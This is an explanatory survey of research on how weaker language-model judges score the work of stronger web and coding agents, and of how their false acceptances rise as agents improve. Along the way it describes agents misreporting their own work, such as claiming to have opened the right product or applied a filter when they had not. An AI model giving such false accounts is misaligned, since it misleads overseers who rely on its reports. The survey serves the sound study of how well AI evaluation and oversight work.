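# How accurately weaker language models judge the work of stronger agents

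## How a judge's errors are counted when the agent is stronger

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking on a web page, running code or calling a software tool. People who build agents need to know how often the agents succeed. Reading every run by hand is slow, so many teams use a second language model, the judge, which receives the record of a run and returns a verdict of success or failure. The judge is often a smaller or older model than the agent, and the gap grows whenever a team upgrades the agent but not the judge. It is hard to tell whether this makes the verdicts worse, because accuracy, the most familiar score for a judge, changes with the agent's success rate as well as with the judge's mistakes.

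Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, describe a typical mistake. A user asks a web agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent searches a test shopping site, finds a box of Cocoa Puffs, puts it in the cart and stops without buying it. The judge's verdict is nevertheless that the agent "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. An expert labels the same run a failure.

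The trajectory is the record of the run. For a web agent, it is a sequence of observations (a screenshot and a text version of the page), the agent's stated reasoning and its actions, ending with the last page on the screen. Some judges receive only part of it. Researchers score the judge against the expert's answer, called the reference label. On coding tasks, the label usually comes from running software tests instead, and in simulated customer service it can come from the final state of a database.

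In the cereal case the judge made a false acceptance, also called a missed failure. A false rejection is a successful run that the judge calls a failure. Lù and colleagues give an example of one made by a fixed rule instead of a language model. An agent was asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine and replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park. The rule accepted only the park's name by itself, so it marked the reply as a failure.

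### Why people use small or old judges

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which a model judge cut an evaluation's time from 86 hours to 2 and its cost by about 97%. Model judges still cost money, and longer trajectories cost more to judge because providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In *MCAIR* (2026), showing GPT-4o mini the full trajectory instead of the final answer raised the average from about 1,160 tokens per run to 4,960.

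Small judges are also faster, though the size of the gap depends on what is timed. *Our Own Jev* (2026) reports a median of 176 milliseconds per session for a judge with 4 billion parameters, against 1.77 seconds and about $0.006 for a frontier model. With network and request handling included, a thousand sessions took the small judge 18 minutes and the frontier model about half an hour. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests mainly small models because speed requirements make frontier-scale judges impractical in many agent pipelines.

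Teams keep an old judge when they update an agent because, if both changed, they couldn't tell whether a higher score came from the agent or the judge. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, points out that keeping the judge fixed solves this problem only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both versions of the agent. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, describe the same assumption in the common practice of measuring a judge's error rates once, on a hand-labelled sample, and reusing them for every agent.

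Developers also train agents on judges' verdicts, using them to pick successful runs for further training or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both uses require many verdicts, which makes a cheap judge attractive. The agent can improve during this training while its judge stays the same.

### The rates and what they measure

Set the verdicts beside the reference labels and every run falls into one of four groups: successes accepted, successes rejected, failures accepted and failures rejected. For a judge that answers only yes or no, two rates summarise the errors. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, so the false-rejection rate is 1 − TPR. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failed runs that it accepts, which is the false-acceptance rate. With p for the agent's success rate, the usual measures follow:

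- accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)
- precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)
- discrimination = TPR − FPR

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded. It matters most to someone collecting training data, because every false acceptance adds a failed run to the dataset. Discrimination, or Youden's J, is a measure from medical testing that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts failed runs at the same rate as successful ones.

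The formulas for accuracy and precision include the success rate p, but the formula for J does not. Largely for this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend J for choosing judges in *Balanced Accuracy*. They compare two judges on 1,000 examples, 8.3% of which belong to the class the judge is supposed to detect. One judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) but lower J (0.49 against 0.61), because its accuracy comes from the common class and it misses more of the rare one.

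J is also useful for comparing agents. The success rate that a judge reports is FPR + J × p. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for two agents, the reported difference between them is J times the true difference, so a judge with J = 0.5 shrinks a real gain of 10 points to 5. Collot and colleagues state that their analysis assumes error rates stay stable across the models being compared. That assumption may not hold for a stronger agent. A change in p alone does not change J, but TPR and FPR can change when the judge sees different runs.

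Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, with 0.5 for chance. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) scores judges of customer-service agents this way. AUROC needs no cut-off but a verdict does, so a judge can rank runs somewhat better than chance and still give useless verdicts. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge gave each of 292 web-agent runs a probability that the agent had caused unintended side effects. The probability never exceeded 0.425, so at a cut-off of 0.5 the judge flagged no runs and J was zero. Its AUROC was 0.617, although this figure is rough because only 19 runs had side effects.

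### A worked example

Suppose one judge assesses 1,000 runs by a weak agent and 1,000 by a strong one. The numbers are invented.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate p | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Successes accepted / rejected | 240 / 60 | 675 / 75 |
| Failures accepted / rejected | 210 / 490 | 175 / 75 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 75% |
| Precision | 53% | 79% |
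| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The judge accepts 70% of the stronger agent's failed runs, up from 30% for the weaker agent. Yet its accuracy stays about the same, and its precision rises a great deal. Even the number of false acceptances falls, from 210 to 175, because the stronger agent has far fewer failed runs.

The cause is that the judge's accuracy on successes and failures is weighted by how common each is. Failures make up 70% of the weak agent's runs, so the judge's overall accuracy depends mostly on how it handles failures. They make up 25% of the strong agent's runs. If TPR and FPR had stayed at 0.80 and 0.30, the change in p alone would have raised accuracy to 77.5% and precision to 89%. The observed accuracy of 75% and precision of 79% are therefore a decline, which is visible only by comparison with the figures expected from the old error rates.

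A program that accepted every run by the strong agent would be right 75% of the time, the same as the judge. The judge's rejections are also less reliable for the strong agent. Of the 550 weak-agent runs that the judge rejects, 490 (89%) are real failures, compared with 75 of the 150 strong-agent runs that it rejects (50%). A developer who looks for bugs among the rejected strong-agent runs would therefore find a working run half the time.

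Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether judging has become worse. A study has to report TPR and FPR separately for each agent, or at least J and one of those rates, because J alone does not show whether a judge has become too lenient or too strict.

### Three ways to vary the gap

The capability gap is how much more capable the agent is than the judge. Researchers can widen it from either end.

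One design keeps the judge the same and switches to stronger agents. Li gave the same judges code patches from 35 publicly released coding agents for the same 250 software issues. This design is closest to what happens when a team upgrades its agent, and it can show directly whether the judge accepts the stronger agents' failures more often. Its weakness is that the agents' runs may also differ in ways other than the agents' strength.

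Another design keeps the runs fixed and swaps in weaker judges. Lù and colleagues had 12 judges assess the same collection of web-agent runs. The tasks, runs and labels are identical for every judge, so any difference in scores must come from the judge or the way it receives the trajectory. But the set of agents is also fixed, so the results don't show whether a small judge that may do well on a weak agent's clumsy failures would do as well on a stronger agent's failures.

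A grid design varies both the agent and the judge. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), five models write plans of tool calls and six judges score them. A grid can test whether a weaker judge loses more accuracy on strong agents' work than on weak agents' work, which neither of the other designs can do properly. But it needs many evaluations. Verma and colleagues collected 321,648 paired evaluations, far too many for people to label, so the reference comes from a deterministic scoring program and the tasks are synthetic.

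In practice these designs overlap. Lù and colleagues' collection contains four agents, and Li reanalysed it to compare agents under a fixed judge. But a grid of several judges and several agents is useful only if they can all be placed on a common scale.

### Why the gap is hard to measure

No scale of model strength is in general use, so studies use the agent's success rate, the model's size or its release date instead.

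Success rate is useful because it measures performance on the tasks at hand, but it reflects the whole agent, including the software around the model and the amount of reasoning the developer allows. In some of Li's pairs of old and new versions, the model stays the same and only the surrounding software or the reasoning effort changes. Which agent ranks higher can also depend on the tasks. For example, by the expert labels of Lù and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on one set of web tasks and lost to it on another. A bigger problem is that the judge often has no success rate, because nobody ran it as an agent on the same tasks. Even when it has one, the rate doesn't directly measure how well it judges, because doing a task and checking someone else's attempt are different skills.

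Parameter counts are available for open models but mostly missing for commercial ones. Even available counts can be ambiguous. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the judges in *Counsel* (2026), has 120 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion of them at a time. Larger models are also not reliably better judges. When Verma and colleagues showed the judges the correct plan, QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, best matched the reference, although the other judges included frontier systems.

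Release dates are public, but a newer model can easily be the weaker one, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their flagships. A more recent judge may also have seen a public benchmark's problems and solutions during training, a possibility Li raises for the coding tasks. That would make the judge look better on those tasks without making it a better judge of new ones.

### What else can change the error rates

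If a study finds that the judge's false positive rate rises with the agent's success rate, there are three other explanations to consider before attributing the rise to the capability gap.

A judge's false positive rate (FPR), the share of failed runs it accepts, can differ between agents because they fail different tasks. A weak agent fails both easy and hard tasks, while a strong agent fails mostly hard ones. For example, a judge might accept 10% of failed runs on easy tasks and 60% on hard tasks, whichever agent produced them. If the weak agent's failures are half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, the judge's FPR for that agent is 35%. If the strong agent fails only hard tasks, the judge's FPR for it is 60%, even though the judge treats both agents identically. The FPR would instead be lower for the strong agent if failures on hard tasks were easier to spot.

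Li removes this effect with within-task contrasts. For each task that the agent failed, Li takes the judge's acceptance of that run (1 or 0) and subtracts the share of other agents' failed runs on the same task that the judge accepted. Li then averages the results, weighting each task equally. In the invented case, the judge accepts 60% of each agent's failures on the same hard tasks, so the contrast would be zero. The same calculation on successful runs gives a contrast for TPR, and the difference between the two contrasts shows whether discrimination is lower for that agent than for its peers. To check that a contrast is more than noise, Li compares it with the results of many random shuffles of the verdicts among agents within each task and label.

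The method counts a task only if at least one other agent has the same outcome on it, so a task that a single agent failed drops out of the failure contrast. A contrast is relative to the group of agents, so it gives no absolute error rate, and contrasts from different groups are not directly comparable. A contrast above zero also does not by itself show that an agent's capability causes the judge's errors. Ameur and colleagues stress that a judge receives trajectories and need not know which agent produced them, so its errors may depend on the length of the run, the number of tool calls or the kind of failure, any of which can differ between two agents on the same task.

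Wrong reference labels are harder to deal with, and they can produce the same pattern that a study is looking for. Suppose that, for both of the earlier agents, with 300 and 750 real successes in 1,000 runs, the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of real failures, and the reference wrongly fails 10% of real successes. The weak agent's 730 labelled failures then include 30 real successes, and the strong agent's 325 include 75. The judge correctly accepts most of these successes, but each acceptance is counted as a false one. Its measured FPR is therefore 32% for the weak agent and 44% for the strong one, even though the judge and the labelling are equally accurate for both. Comparing agents within a task does not fix this, because even on a single task a strong agent's labelled failure is more likely than a weak agent's to be a success that the reference got wrong.

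Label errors this large are quite possible. When Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's runs on WebArena, a set of web tasks, the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. Software tests also reject some correct patches and accept some wrong ones. A check of a database's final state can pass an agent that broke the rules before reaching that state.

Judges may also favor agents from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of four judges showed the strongest preference for service agents from its own family. *GAUGE* (2026) measures the difference between a Claude judge's ratings and a GPT judge's. The Claude judge's ratings were higher relative to the GPT judge's by an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale when the agent was a Claude model, though the two judges still ranked the agents in much the same order. *Play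 Favorites* (2025) finds own-family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

These results concern ratings, and a model from the judge's own family might deserve a high rating. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that earlier researchers used tasks with verifiable answers to separate favouritism from better work. Li's contrasts come closer to separating the two because they compare runs with the same label, but they provide little evidence of favouritism. Of 14 same-family contrasts on web tasks, three differed detectably from zero, and in one of those the Llama judge was harsher on Llama's failures than on other agents' failures.

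Whether the judge and agent share a model family matters most in small studies. If there are only two agents, and the stronger one shares a family with the judge, a higher rate of false acceptance could come from its capability, its family or some habit peculiar to that model, and those runs alone can't be used to tell which. *Counsel* at least has judges assess agents from their own family and from another. Separating the effects of family and capability also requires strong and weak agents within each family.

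## Web agents: language-model judges against expert labels

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,302 web-agent trajectories, each labeled by an expert as a success or failure. The 351 tasks come from five older benchmarks. WebArena uses six self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a map, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images. AssistantBench uses live websites. WorkArena consists of basic jobs in ServiceNow, a software platform for office work, and WorkArena++ combines several such jobs into one task. Four models attempted the tasks: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama can't read images, so it wasn't tested on VisualWebArena.

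Six researchers who work on web agents wrote the labels and settled doubtful cases by discussion. By Li's count, the 89.3% agreement mentioned earlier comes from 84 test runs, so the two annotators disagreed on about nine. A judge that matched the experts on 90% of such runs would do about as well as another expert.

The agents and judges all date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Their scores are out of date, but they still allow a fair comparison between smaller and larger judges.

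### What each judge reads

The twelve judges use three designs. Nine use a simple one by Lù and colleagues, in which the model gets the goal, a list of the agent's actions with the reasoning it gave for each, and the last page. The page is shown either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of its buttons, links and other elements. Two judges use an earlier design called AER, in which GPT-4o reads a similar list along with the final screenshot or a caption of it. In the remaining judge, NNetNav, Llama 3.3 reads a summary of how the page changed from step to step and gives a rating from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success.

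Most of these judges therefore rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge repeated this claim and accepted the run. In another run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted that claim too.

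In one experiment, GPT-4o mini judged runs from the agent's account alone, without seeing the last page. It reached a precision of 60.7% and accepted 73.9% of the successful runs. Adding the page's accessibility tree raised those figures to 61.5% and 86.1%, so it helped the judge recognise successes but did little to help it catch failures. Precision was lower with both the screenshot and the tree (62.1%) than with the screenshot alone (64.5%).

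### Smaller and larger judges on the same runs

Lù and colleagues report each judge's precision and recall (another name for TPR) on a test set of 1,106 runs. The success rates they give for each agent imply that 295 of these runs succeeded and 811 failed. These counts, combined with precision and recall, give the last two columns below.

| Judge | Last page shown as | Precision | TPR | FPR | J |
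|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 14% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | tree | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | tree | 67.7% | 79.0% | 14% | 0.65 |
| NNetNav | summary of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% | 0.55 |
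| Rule-based checkers | (varies by task) | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 0.52 |

When both read the accessibility tree, GPT-4o mini accepts about 159 of the 811 failed runs, and the larger GPT-4o accepts about 106. But GPT-4o mini also rejects slightly fewer successful runs, so its J is only a little lower, and the two judges differ mostly in leniency. With screenshots, GPT-4o mini is slightly worse on both failed and successful runs.

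On WorkArena++, GPT-4o mini's leniency helped it recognise 77% of the successful runs, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. However, just under half of the runs it accepted had succeeded. GPT-4o would be the better choice for collecting training data, but GPT-4o mini might suit someone who wants to avoid discarding good runs.

A model's skill as an agent did not reliably predict its skill as a judge. The four models tested as agents also served as judges. Llama 3.3 was the weakest agent, even on the tasks that all four attempted, yet its J was close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent. Qwen2.5-VL completed fewer tasks than Claude or GPT-4o but had the highest J of the twelve judges. The differences in J are small, and the four models were fairly similar in capability, so the comparison can't rule out a larger effect across a wider range of capability.

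The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers, like the one that rejected the Acadia answer, mostly err by rejecting successful runs, whereas the lenient judges tend to accept failed ones. Of the checkers' roughly 162 errors on the test set, about 130 are rejected successes. This difference doesn't show in overall accuracy, which is 85% for the checkers and 86% for the GPT-4o judge.

The checkers also underrate some agents more than others. Experts gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 33.0%, while the checkers gave it 20.4%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 22.3% and 19.5%. So at least 15% of the Claude runs that the checkers marked as failures were real successes, compared with at least 3% for Qwen. A language-model judge measured against the checkers would therefore seem too lenient with Claude, for the reason given earlier. Lù and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation that used such a reference,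 scoring four judges against WebArena's checker.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a partial remedy. People review every run that the automatic checker failed, and they change the label only if the evidence shows that the agent met the task's requirements. If the agent's account conflicts with what the reviewers see in the environment, they go by the environment. But they change labels only from fail to pass, so a failed run that the checker wrongly passed is still labeled a success.

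### Which agents' failures the judges accept

Lù and colleagues give judge scores for all four agents combined, so their results don't show whether the judges did worse on the stronger agents. Li's reanalysis separates the agents and applies the within-task contrasts described earlier to the verdicts of 15 evaluators (14 language-model judges and the rule-based checkers).

All 15 evaluators accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 percentage points on average, and accepted Llama 3.3's less often, by 6.7 points on average. The uncertainty interval for the difference excluded zero in seven evaluators for Claude and in 12 for Llama. The evaluators judged GPT-4o's runs much as they judged other agents' runs.

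Li then ranked the agents by success rate and by how readily each evaluator accepted their failures. The average rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two orders always matched. The average correlation between success rate and discrimination was −0.76, so the evaluators were generally worse at telling the stronger agents' successes from their failures, mostly because they accepted a larger share of the failures. They also tended to accept a smaller share of the stronger agents' successes, but that correlation was weaker (−0.43).

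These figures are less decisive than they sound, because four agents can be ranked in only 24 orders. A perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24, or two in 24 if a perfect reversal also counted. The exact p-value for the observed pattern is 0.17, or four orders out of 24. The agreement among 15 evaluators doesn't fix this, because they all judged the same four agents' runs and several use the same underlying model. If Claude's failures looked convincing for some reason unrelated to its ability, all 15 could make the same mistake.

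Capability also explains the details only loosely. Claude and GPT-4o had almost the same success rate (33.0% and 31.3%, a difference of about five runs in 300), but judges were unusually likely to accept failures only from Claude. The clearest result is for Llama, which was also the only text-only agent. Each contrast compares one agent with the others, so if judges were harsh only towards Llama, the other agents' contrasts would rise too. Li added the contrasts after the first analysis of this dataset and describes them as exploratory. The reanalysis also found that judges accepted failures more often on tasks that other agents had solved, which complicates any comparison of raw error rates.

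Even modest errors can change which agent ranks first when two agents are close. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that the expert labels rank Claude 3.7 Sonnet first on AgentRewardBench, while GPT-4o mini's labels rank GPT-4o first. The simpler explanation is that the two agents were nearly tied, since their difference of 1.7 points is smaller than the 2-point margin that Huang requires before calling one agent better in practice. There is little evidence that the change came from GPT-4o mini's bias toward its own model family, as only one of Li's 30 contrasts for GPT-4o differed detectably from zero.

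### Much smaller judges

*To Jev or Not to Jev* tests decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing out their reasoning. One of them, Kev-4B, is the small judge from the earlier example that flagged no side effects in 292 runs from AgentRewardBench. Larger judges had also done badly on this question, but by flagging too many runs. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree flagged 92% of the runs that had side effects, but only about 8% of the runs it flagged actually had any.

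Kev-4B's lack of reasoning may matter more than its size. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to ordinary prompts, Kev-4B picked the correct answer 66.6% of the time. An ordinary language model of the same size scored 65.6% when it had to answer immediately and 84.0% when it could reason first. However, JudgeBench items are far shorter than a web agent's trajectory, and length is a separate difficulty. On long inputs, even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

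### Online-Mind2Web: is agreement lower for stronger agents?

A wider range of agents makes for a better test of the judges. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run, and a third resolved disagreements. Four of the agents succeeded about 30% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 reached 56.3% and OpenAI's Operator reached 61.3%.

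Their judge, WebJudge, works in three steps. A model first lists the task's requirements. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the relevant ones. Finally, it reads the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and gives a verdict. WebJudge doesn't read the agent's reasoning or its final reply, because Xue and colleagues found that the replies often contained false claims.

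They report each agent's success rate according to people and according to the judge, and how often the two agreed. These figures determine the judge's error rates. GPT-4o, for example, disagreed with people on 18.2% of Operator's runs and put the success rate 10.5 points too high. False acceptances and false rejections therefore add up to 18.2% of the runs and differ by 10.5 points, so they are about 14.4% and 3.9%. Since 38.7% of Operator's runs failed, the judge accepted about 37% of the failures. The same calculation for the other agents gives the FPR and J columns below.

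| Agent | Success (people) | GPT-4o: agreement | GPT-4o: FPR | GPT-4o: J | o4-mini: agreement | o4-mini: FPR | o4-mini: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 86.7% | 16% | 0.77 | 85.3% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 86.0% | 14% | 0.73 | 86.3% | 9% | 0.65 |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 81.4% | 21% | 0.65 | 89.3% | 5% | 0.71 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 86.3% | 14% | 0.74 | 87.0% | 6% | 0.63 |
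| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 79.1% | 28% | 0.57 | 82.3% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Operator | 61.3% | 81.8% | 37% | 0.57 | 83.7% | 17% | 0.67 |

Agreement with the expert labels is lower for the two stronger agents. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement averages 85.1% for the four weaker agents and 80.5% for the two stronger ones. With o4-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers, the averages are 87.0% and 83.0%. The two declines have different causes.

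GPT-4o was worse at telling success from failure on the stronger agents. It accepted 14% to 21% of the weaker agents' failures, but 28% of Claude 3.7's and 37% of Operator's. Its false rejections show no clear trend. If it had kept its average error rates from the weaker agents, its agreement with the expert labels would have risen slightly on the stronger ones, to about 86.5%.

o4-mini's agreement fell because the mix of runs changed. It rejected about a quarter of the weaker agents' successes but accepted few of their failures, so its agreement falls when successes become more common. With the same error rates, it would have agreed with the experts on about 81% of the stronger agents' runs, slightly below the actual 83%. Its J hardly changed, because it accepted a larger share of Operator's failures (about 20 of 116) but rejected a smaller share of Operator's successes.

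On the same runs, the judge with weaker reasoning became worse at telling successful runs from failed ones when the agents were stronger, while the judge with stronger reasoning did not. This would be expected if the capability gap matters, but the comparison covers only two judges and two strong agents, and it does not control for task difficulty. Claude 3.7 and Operator completed 90.4% and 83.1% of the easy tasks, so their failures come almost entirely from the medium and hard ones. Operator's runs are also long, often with more than 100 screenshots.

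Operator's failures may also be harder to spot because a page with a slightly wrong filter can look very much like the right page. More than half of its failures (57.7%) involved filters or sorting, such as a wrong price range. The weaker agents more often ignored requirements, repeated themselves or gave up early. GPT-4o might also judge Operator leniently because the same company developed both, though this wouldn't explain its leniency towards Claude 3.7.

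A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. Xue and colleagues tested AER, which uses only the final screenshot. With GPT-4o, its agreement with people fell from an average of 82.4% on the weaker agents to 73.6% on the stronger ones. With o4-mini, it fell from 83.9% to 70.7%, so better reasoning did not make up for the missing screenshots. A third judge, from the WebVoyager benchmark, uses the screenshots and the agent's final reply. With GPT-4o, it agreed with people about 74% of the time for both groups. This stability is weak evidence of reliability, because the judge often accepted failed runs based on a false final reply, and a lenient judge is right more often when more runs succeed.

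A small model can do part of WebJudge's work without much loss in agreement. In WebJudge-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model describes and selects the screenshots, and a larger model still gives the verdict. Average agreement was 87.0%, slightly higher than when o4-mini did every step, even though the small model's training data included no runs by Claude 3.7 or Operator.

WebJudge also did well on AgentRewardBench, where none of the original twelve judges had reached a precision of 70%. With o4-mini it reached 82.0%, but it also rejected many successful runs. On WebArena, the experts' labels gave success rates of 55.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 42.3% for GPT-4o, while WebJudge's labels gave 33.3% and 32.1%, reducing a lead of almost 13 points to about one. WebJudge's precision makes it useful for picking training examples, but these results suggest it is a poor way to measure progress.

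### Judges from 2026

The highest agreement with people on Online-Mind2Web, 96.5% to 97.4% of runs, comes from *WebRetriever* (2026). Its judge runs on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and also reads the requests that the browser sends to the website. But the comparison covers only SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, all with success rates of about 30%, so it can't show whether the judge would agree with people as often on Operator's runs.

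*StructAgent* (2026) checks a smaller judge, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B, with a procedure modelled on WebJudge. The judge matched human labels on 129 of 150 examples, with seven false acceptances and 14 false rejections. The paper calls the judge conservative because it made more false rejections than false acceptances, but whether it is conservative depends on how many of the 150 runs succeeded. If 105 did, the judge would have rejected 13% of the successes and accepted 16% of the failures, so it would not have been stricter than it was lenient. The paper also gives no breakdown by agent.

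There is one hint that the same judge accepts a larger share of failures in newer runs. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested WebJudge, again with o4-mini, on a new set of human-labelled trajectories. It accepted at least 22% of the failures, compared with 5% to 17% for the six agents in the table above. The WebVoyager judge accepted at least 45%. But the trajectories are different, and the labelling standards may be too. Rosset and colleagues fail a run for an unrequested side effect, such as buying a warranty along with the product. A judge that doesn't check for side effects will accept more failures, however capable the agent is.

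Rosset and colleagues' own judge, which uses GPT-5.2, accepted between 1% and 8% of failures. It writes a list of criteria before seeing the trajectory, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and separately checks for side effects. The researchers credit these design choices for the improvement and estimate that better criteria alone produced about half of the gain in agreement with people during development. But GPT-5.2 is much newer than o4-mini or GPT-4o, so the comparison with the older judges doesn't separate the effect of a stronger model from that of a better procedure.

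## Coding agents: fixed judges and increasingly capable agents on SWE-bench Verified

The web studies compared four to six agents at a time, too few to show whether a judge gets steadily worse as agents improve. Coding allows a larger test because developers have published the work of dozens of agents on the same tasks, and software tests can label that work without an expert reading every run. In September 2026, Li gave the patches of 35 coding agents to a fixed set of judges. The weakest agent solved 20.0% of its tasks and the strongest solved 77.6%.

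The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that people have screened. An issue is a report of a bug or a request for a change. The agent receives the issue and the project's code and submits a patch, which is a list of edits to the code. The benchmark applies the patch and runs the project's tests, including those the maintainers wrote to check their own fix. If the tests pass, the reference label is "success".

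### The agents and what the judges see

All 35 agents run on mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model type commands into a shell. They differ mainly in the model, so their success rates depend more on the model than in most comparisons. Li started from 48 public submissions, kept those with complete results and available patches, and drew 250 of the 500 issues, sampling at random within each project, which gives 8,750 patches.

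The judge sees the name of the project, the issue and the patch. It doesn't see the rest of the code, the tests or the commands that the agent ran. The prompt asks whether the patch fixes the problem in the way the maintainers would expect, and whether the tests for the issue would pass, so the judge has to predict the result of tests that it can't read. This design removes one cause of error that was common on web tasks. A judge can't repeat an agent's false account of its own work if it never receives the account. (In a separate randomised test, adding the agent's final message to the patch did not detectably raise false acceptance on average.)

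The study is a preprint by a single author. Li wrote the plan before collecting the main verdicts, and added the prediction about stronger agents before reading any of them, but kept the plan in a private repository. The code and individual verdicts are private too, so outsiders can't confirm that order of events or rerun the analysis. Li planned to use four judges, but a provider's outage stopped the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, after 7,653 patches. The main results therefore rest on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, which all judged the same 8,743 patches. Claude's errors also varied from agent to agent on the patches it judged, but Li doesn't report whether they rose with the agents' success. GPT-6 Sol also helped design the study, write its code and draft the paper.

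### How often the judges are wrong

| Judge | Failed patches accepted: median agent | Lowest and highest agent | Correct patches rejected: median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

These results are poor compared with those of the web judges, most of which accepted between 13% and 20% of failed runs on AgentRewardBench. Combining the medians gives a rough J of 0.21 for GPT-5 mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.38 for GPT-6 Sol, whereas the older GPT-4o reached about 0.7 on web runs. A failed web run often ends on a visibly wrong page, but a failed patch usually looks reasonable, and the judge has to find the flaw without running the code.

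GPT-6 Sol accepts fewer failed patches partly because it is stricter, and it also has a higher rate of false rejection. Strictness alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-6 Sol also has the highest J of the three.

For an agent that resolves 65% of issues, accepting every patch would be right 65% of the time. A judge with GPT-5 mini's median error rates would be right about 68% of the time, and one with GPT-6 Sol's about 72%.

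### Judges accept more of the stronger agents' failures

The rates in the table also vary widely between agents. GPT-5 mini accepts fewer than one in ten of one agent's failed patches and nine in ten of another's. Some of this variation is noise, because the strongest agents have few failures to judge (an agent that solves 77.6% of 250 issues leaves 56 failed patches). Some could also arise because the agents fail on different issues. Li therefore used the within-task contrast, which compares each failed patch with other agents' failed patches for the same issue.

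The contrast rises with the agent's success rate. The rank correlation is +0.827 for Gemini, +0.764 for GPT-5 mini and +0.865 for GPT-6 Sol, an average of +0.819. When Li split the agents into a stronger and a weaker half, the contrast was 21 to 26 percentage points higher in the stronger half, depending on the judge. The same pattern appeared among the four web agents, where it could easily have been chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the result with 35 agents, because none of 9,999 random reassignments of the success rates among the agents produced an average correlation as strong.

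The judges' discrimination between correct and failed patches falls as agents improve. Its average rank correlation with agent success is −0.747, and the three judges' figures lie between −0.718 and −0.783. This happens almost entirely because the judges accept a larger share of the stronger agents' failed patches. They also accept a larger share of those agents' correct patches, which by itself would improve discrimination, but acceptance of failed patches rises faster. A team that checked only whether its judge was rejecting correct patches would wrongly conclude that the judge had improved.

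Li tested several mundane explanations for the trend. In 271 cases the agent submitted an empty patch, which every judge correctly rejected. If weak agents did this more often, their failures would look easy to catch, but leaving these cases out lowers the average correlation only slightly, to +0.777. The missing Gemini verdicts clustered on a few issues, and dropping those issues leaves the correlation at +0.815. The method itself doesn't create the trend either. In 200 random shuffles of the verdicts within each issue and label, the average correlation was about zero, and no shuffle came close to the real correlation.

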